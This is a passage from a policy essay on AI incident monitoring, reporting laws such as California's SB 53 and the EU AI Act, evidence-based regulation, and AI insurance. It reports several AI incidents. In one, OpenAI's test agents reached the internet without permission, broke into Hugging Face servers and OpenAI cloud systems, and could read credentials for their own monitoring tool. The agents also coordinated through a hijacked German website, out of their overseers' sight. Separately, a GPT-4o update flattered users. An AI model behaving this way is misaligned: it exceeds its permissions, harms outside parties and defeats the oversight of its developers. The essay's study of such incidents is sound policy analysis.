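Monitoring worked about as well here as anyone could expect, because the flattery was obvious, it began with the update, and OpenAI had a working older version to restore. Restoring it could not so easily help people who had already acted on the model's advice. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode was prompted by a newspaper report about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling". That kind of harm would take much longer than a weekend to show up.

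OpenAI afterwards added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good. It also planned an "alpha" phase for users who want to try some updates early, and said it would announce even subtle changes, which it had not done in April.

Withdrawal gets harder when people are attached to a product. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days.

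### An alarm that staff did not act on

Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about suspicious activity on 27 June 2026. The models were still in internal testing, in exercises that measured how well they could exploit software flaws. Staff traced the activity to agents that had turned a piece of software into a message board and were using it to move through the network. The company's tests were not designed to find this behaviour. A month earlier, another team had seen an agent use the board and had also seen agents reach the internet without permission.

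The staff on call decided not to stop the test. In July the agents broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the breach, agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

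The behaviour was traceable, and the tool detected it weeks before the breach, but nobody used the power to stop the test. A developer can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which alerts stop a run automatically, so that a tired engineer does not have to justify the interruption.

### Duties to monitor and report

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws.

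| Rule | Deadline for reports | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for the most severe or widespread incidents | Duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; under the code of practice, 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
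| California's SB 53, frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |

The EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. They must also report serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to health or a breach of fundamental rights. DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in the Act's definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined. *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a guide for software developers, says a supplier must report once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Slow psychological harm may therefore go unreported, because its cause is hard to establish.

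Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model. When these powers took effect, the unit that uses them had 36 people, according to The Next Web.

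The system's first months have been untidy. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how OpenAI's agents took over a disused German website for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, partly to pass messages to one another. OpenAI filed a report, but the Commission would not say when. The date matters because the takeover happened in the spring and the company's leadership had known about it for weeks before OpenAI confirmed it publicly on 5 September. The takeover caused no measurable harm, so neither deadline in the code clearly applied. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports the Commission's confirmation that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on another case, known as the RubyGems incident.

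The Act also covers unreleased models poorly, because these duties begin when a developer puts a model on the market. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was never released. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report that breach but that similar ones in future may escape the rule. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the breach. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about their summer incidents, but the Office found these insufficient and formally asked both companies for more.

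California says its law did not cover the Hugging Face breach (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, bodily injury or worse. The fourth requires a model to use deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

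The fourth category comes close to a circular requirement. A developer often needs an investigation to learn whether a model deceived anyone or whether the risk of catastrophe has grown, but the report is supposed to prompt that investigation. Lawmakers could avoid the problem by requiring reports of events that a developer can recognise at once. OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, has proposed something similar. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, quotes the company's complaint that such safeguards had caused great cost and delay, and one expert's view that they could also hold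 back smaller competitors.

Outsiders can't yet tell how many reports California has received. The state will publish its first anonymised summaries in 2027, according to ObjectSecurity's *CA SB 53*. SB 53 gives California no power to withdraw a model, so even a prompt and complete report would leave that decision to the developer.

### Checking the monitor

A monitor judged only by the incidents it catches looks perfect. Suppose 50 dangerous incidents happen in a year and the monitor catches 30. If the developer has no other way of finding incidents, its records will show 30 incidents, all of them caught. If the monitor then deteriorates and catches only ten a year, the records will still show every incident as caught, and the system will seem three times safer.

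Airports deal with this problem by planting test cases. Some luggage scanners occasionally add the image of a weapon to the picture of a real bag, and supervisors count how often the staff notice. An AI developer could mix 200 invented incidents into its ordinary traffic without telling the people who review alerts. If they catch 120, the catch rate is about 60%, plus or minus seven percentage points. The developer can then estimate from the 30 real incidents in its records that about 50 occurred.

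Planted cases test the staff as well as the software. A fake alert in the spring could have shown OpenAI how its on-call staff would respond to a real one in June. Regular planted requests could have revealed the gap in Anthropic's classifiers long before eleven months had passed.

The estimate applies only to incidents like the planted ones, and a developer can plant only incidents it can imagine. Probably no one at OpenAI would have thought to test for agents holding conversations on an abandoned German website. A capable agent may also interfere with the monitor. Sabin reports that the secrets OpenAI's agents could read in July included credentials for the sensors of the company's monitoring tool.

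Independent reports can reveal failures the developer did not imagine. Suppose users, victims and outside researchers find 20 incidents, 12 of which the monitor had already caught. This again suggests a catch rate of 60%. The calculation assumes that outsiders are as likely to find incidents the monitor missed as ones it caught. In practice, both probably find the most conspicuous incidents, so the true catch rate is likely to be lower.

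Outsiders have a good record of detecting incidents so far. Hugging Face detected the breach of its own systems and announced it five days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible. Outside researchers found the takeover of the German website, which all the monitoring in place had missed. California accepts reports from the public through the same portal that developers use (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). But the law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the state to review developers' reports and only allows it to review the public's. The public's reports are more useful for checking whether developers notice and report their own failures.

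### Whether the public are test subjects

Releasing a system and then watching for failures makes its users part of an experiment, and unlike volunteers in a drug trial, they may not know it. In April 2025, OpenAI gave a new version of its model to hundreds of millions of people within two days and did not announce it, because it expected the change to be subtle. The new version flattered users, and some of the people most likely to be harmed by this would also have had trouble recognizing the problem.

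OpenAI replies that tests cannot catch everything, and that real use helps it find subtle or new problems and learn what matters to people. This is the main argument for iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successive models and learning from each one. Defenders add that society adapts better to a series of modest changes than to one large one, and that it is better to make mistakes while models are still too weak to do great damage. No laboratory test would have revealed, for example, how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. OpenAI calls this one of its biggest lessons from April and says it had not seen as much of this use even a year before.

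The argument is sound for failures that only real use can reveal, but the April update is a poor example of one. Iterative deployment does not excuse a developer for leaving its users to find faults that an ordinary test would have found. OpenAI already knew sycophancy was a risk and had researchers working on related problems, and its own testers had noticed that something was off. A test for sycophancy before release would probably have caught the fault, and the company added such tests within days of withdrawing the update.

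The defence is also weaker when the harm falls on outsiders. A ChatGPT user who dislikes an update can at least stop using the product, but Hugging Face could not opt out, and neither can a pedestrian near a driverless car.

When a developer announces an update, users learn that something has changed but can't refuse it. The developer could let them keep the previous version for a month, unless that version has a serious fault. Researchers could also compare the two groups, though users who choose to wait may differ from those who don't. Assigning volunteers to a version at random, as in drug trials, would give better evidence on psychological harm that develops slowly.

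## Demands for proof of harm before the rules that would reveal it

Many lawmakers want evidence of harm before voting for a law that makes AI developers monitor their systems and report failures. Much of that evidence is in companies' private records, such as logs of attempted misuse and accounts of near misses. Companies have little reason to publish these records unless a law requires it. Lawmakers may therefore lack the evidence they want partly because they have not required companies to disclose it.

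Under the circular requirements in release decisions, a developer without evidence of safety may have to delay its product. When a legislature lacks evidence of harm, this requirement delays the rule instead, and the developer continues deploying. Deployment then produces plenty of data, most of which only the developer sees.

Some evidence of harm becomes public even when no rule requires disclosure, so the loop is not strict. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI revealed its part in the Hugging Face breach although California's law did not require it to, and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days.

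Voluntary disclosure, however, makes silence hard to interpret. Suppose a lawmaker thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has had a serious incident, and a 30% chance that the public would hear about it if it had. If the public hears of nothing, the lawmaker's estimate should fall only to about 15%. If a reporting law raised the chance of the public hearing to 90%, silence would lower the estimate to about 2%. A lawmaker who suspects the fears are exaggerated therefore also has a reason to want the law.

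### Too early or too late

David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but does not know what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission of the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

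The Collingridge dilemma is not circular, because knowledge of a technology's effects arrives with time whether or not anyone regulates it. Meanwhile, society loses the ability to act on that knowledge. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct if they prove wrong.

Policymakers can face an evidence dilemma, in which they must choose between acting on thin evidence and waiting while exposed to harm. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues attribute this dilemma to AI systems improving quickly while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and difficult to assess. The Boston laboratory trial was one example of this delay. Bengio and colleagues also warn that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work.

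Lawmakers can act on the available evidence despite either dilemma. The disclosure loop makes both dilemmas worse, because waiting for evidence can also prevent it from becoming available.

### Rules that restrict and rules that reveal

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing of some models before release. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

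Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, use this episode to argue that too high a standard of evidence makes evidence harder to collect. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Ignorance about AI's risks can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, though not always a decisive one. It is also a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they would help us learn about those risks.

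The argument also relies on a claim that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on why its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Researchers study what they can measure, so they know more about openly offensive answers than about subtle prejudice. Past records are also a poor guide to unprecedented failures, as when the space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it was destroyed on its tenth.

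Companies may also avoid creating evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms that if an engineer describes a design fault in an email, an opposing lawyer could use it in court. If only careful companies write down dangers, they take on a legal risk that careless ones avoid. A law that requires every developer to document its risk assessments removes much of the careless companies' advantage.

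Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would produce evidence, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, reports on use after release and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and partly adopted five. The United States had fully adopted one, a government institute that studies AI.

"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" compares some calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's tactics. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that demanding scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". Tobacco companies exploited uncertainty, but that history cannot show whether a particular critic of AI regulation is acting in bad faith. The distinction between rules that restrict AI and rules that reveal its harms is a better argument, because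 it holds even if everyone is sincere.

Many advocates of evidence-based policy support rules that would produce evidence. By 2025, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and others wanted governments to encourage testing before release, make large developers disclose their safety practices, track harms after release and protect independent researchers from legal threats. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared after Governor Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, likewise recommends policies that generate evidence for later decisions.

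The remaining disagreement is mostly about when evidence is strong enough to justify a restriction. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) points out that public health has an established system for grading evidence, while AI policy has no established way for scientists to reach a consensus. Without one, opponents of a rule can keep asking for more proof, and supporters can treat each new incident as enough. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance which findings would trigger which rules.

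### The case against early rules

An early rule may be wrong and still hard to repeal. SB 1047 covered models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power, and critics warned that this threshold would become obsolete. As Carnegie Endowment (2025) summarises the objection, the law could eventually have covered routine development while missing smaller models that gained dangerous capabilities through more efficient training.

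Casper and colleagues reply that a poorly placed threshold does little damage in a process rule, because the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork. That is fair for models the rule covers by mistake, but it does not deal with the dangerous models the rule misses. The government would still know nothing about those, and officials might even take the lack of reports about them as a good sign.

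Like licensing, early rules can favour large companies over startups. SB 53, the narrower law that California passed in 2025, limits this effect. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, the law's full duties apply to developers that use an extraordinary amount of computing power and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Developers that reach only the computing threshold publish a simpler report.

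The combined burden of different state rules could still be large. Thierer, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, told Congress that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the country and that one or two large states could end up setting the rules for everyone. This objection applies more strongly to the bills as a whole than to laws on the most advanced models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that states are converging on a requirement to publish safety frameworks, though the federal government has opposed state regulation. Even the American Enterprise Institute, which generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

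Disclosure has its own drawbacks. A precise description of a safeguard may help someone bypass it, and a description of a training method may help a rival. A regulator can also receive too much information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "information capture", in which companies gain control over a regulator's decisions through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit.

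Some developers may decide that breaking a disclosure rule costs less than obeying it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) makes this point about a California law that requires developers to describe their training data. A developer that used copyrighted books without permission might prefer a small penalty for silence to a large lawsuit over the books. California's SB 53 has a similar weakness. The law firm O'Melveny puts its maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the law's full duties.

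Critics also fear that disclosure will lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers, as evidence is meant to do. That answer is a little too simple, since lawmakers may react to one vivid incident and ignore extensive statistics, but withholding information from them would not improve their judgment.

### SB 53's first year

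Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, called SB 53 a blueprint for transparency rules that generate evidence. The law, in effect since January 2026, requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks but does not set standards for managing them.

| Information | Who receives it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's safety framework | The public | The promises, but not whether staff keep them |
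| A report on each new model, with a summary of its catastrophic risks | The public | The stated conclusions, but seldom the data behind them |
| Assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing directly |
| Serious incidents | The same office | Anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 |

The public part of this information led to a dispute within weeks. In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had left out safeguards required by its own published framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI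 said GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this, but also that it had no definitive test for that ability and relied on substitutes.

The framework was public, so outsiders could spot the possible violation, but they could not tell whether it was real because that depended on an argument, which they could not check, that the model lacked a relevant capability. SB 53 made the possible violation a legal matter. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law required little more than "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and honesty about it.

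Developers may also change their plans, and SB 53 gives them 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and a justification. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) tested how much readers can learn from developers' own accounts of such changes, including some made before the law. Across eight revisions by six companies, he counted 392 material changes to individual commitments. The accounts did not clearly identify 64% of them. In about half of these unclear cases, the accounts mentioned the general type of commitment but not what had happened to it, and in the rest they gave no indication of the change.

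Developers were less open about weakening their commitments than about strengthening them. Their accounts did not identify 70% of the changes that weakened, removed or moved a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold partly by a doubling of the pace of AI progress. It removed that figure in a later revision, which it announced by saying it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

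The share of unclear changes was 60% in the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five completed afterwards, though eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect. xAI published no account of its June 2026 revision, in which Zhu found 44 material changes. It is unclear whether this broke the law, which does not define a material change. Zhu made the final judgements himself with help from Claude models, and no one else classified the changes independently. His judgements were least reliable in separating clear announcements from vague ones.

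A developer can explain why it changed its framework without disclosing everything it changed. Zhu proposes requiring a list of every material change, or a marked-up copy of the old text. Anthropic has published marked-up copies for five of its seven revisions, but not for its largest. It has also withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate compliance framework, so readers can see its list of changes but cannot check the list against the old texts. A state archive of every version would let them do so at almost no cost.

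It is unclear how much new evidence SB 53 has produced. Leading developers published frameworks and safety reports before the law required them, so its clearest addition to the public record may be that they must continue. The confidential reports on internal use may be more valuable, since outsiders otherwise see very little of it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that these reports cover what the models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is responsible. The public does not know whether the reports California receives cover all of this.

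Lawmakers learned of the Hugging Face breach, the year's most important evidence, from outside the system they had built. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, thinks it was a mistake that the law didn't cover the breach. SB 53 requires the state to revisit the law every year, which gives legislators a chance to correct such mistakes.

Employees could also disclose hidden evidence, and SB 53 forbids retaliation against some whistleblowers. But late amendments narrowed the group it protects, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Employees who are unsure whether the law protects them may say nothing.

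Independent checking is developing more slowly than disclosure. In September 2026, Newsom signed laws creating what his office calls the country's first standards for third-party AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The state has until January 2029 to make its auditor registry fully operational, and the laws do not yet require an audit of any model (de Boer, in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*). Until then, California depends largely on what companies report about themselves and on the few outside assessors they let in.

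### Insurers without loss data

Insurers face a similar loop. They need records of past losses to price coverage for AI failures, but some hospitals, banks and other businesses will not use an AI system unless someone insures it. If few businesses use the system, insurers have few losses to study.

If an insurer covers 100 companies for a year and receives no claims, each company's yearly chance of a claim could still be as high as about 3% under the 3/n limit. For claims of $10 million, a cautious insurer would charge each company $300,000. If the true chance is one in 1,000, the fair price is only $10,000. Careful companies may refuse to pay 30 times the fair price, leaving the insurer with customers who expect to make a claim.

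The problem is worse if all 100 companies use the same model, because one fault could produce 100 claims at once. The insurer would then owe $1 billion, and even at the higher price, it would have collected only $30 million.

Some insurers have responded by withdrawing. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Exclusions protect insurers from losses they cannot price, but an insurer that no longer pays for AI failures will also receive fewer claims from which to learn how often those failures happen.

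Other firms have started selling specialised cover. In spring 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies through underwriters at Lloyd's of London that pay out when an AI tool performs worse than an initial assessment predicted. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, launched that July, planning to combine insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. These firms use tests in place of loss records, so the tests' weaknesses carry over to their insurance.

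An insurer can also start with a low payout limit. If it can lose at most $100,000 on a policy, even a 3% chance of a claim justifies a premium of only about $3,000, which many businesses would accept. The claims will gradually show how often ordinary errors occur. They will reveal much less about rare disasters, for the same reason that a test fleet yields useful data on injuries long before it yields useful data on deaths.

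Public incident reports could help insurers as well as lawmakers, but only if they came with figures on use. An insurer would need to charge very different premiums for ten failures in a million hours of work than for ten in a billion. Bommasani notes that evidence on how people use general-purpose models remains very limited. SB 53 does little to fill that gap, because its incident reports give the number of failures without the amount of use.

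Governments have sometimes broken the loop by sharing the risk of the largest losses. American insurers had no record of nuclear accidents when companies were planning the first commercial reactors in the 1950s. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, private insurers provided $60 million of cover per reactor, the government added up to $500 million, and the law capped the operator's liability at the total. This allowed the industry to start, but it gave operators less reason to prevent accidents costing more than the cap. Victims of such an accident would have had to rely on Congress for the rest.
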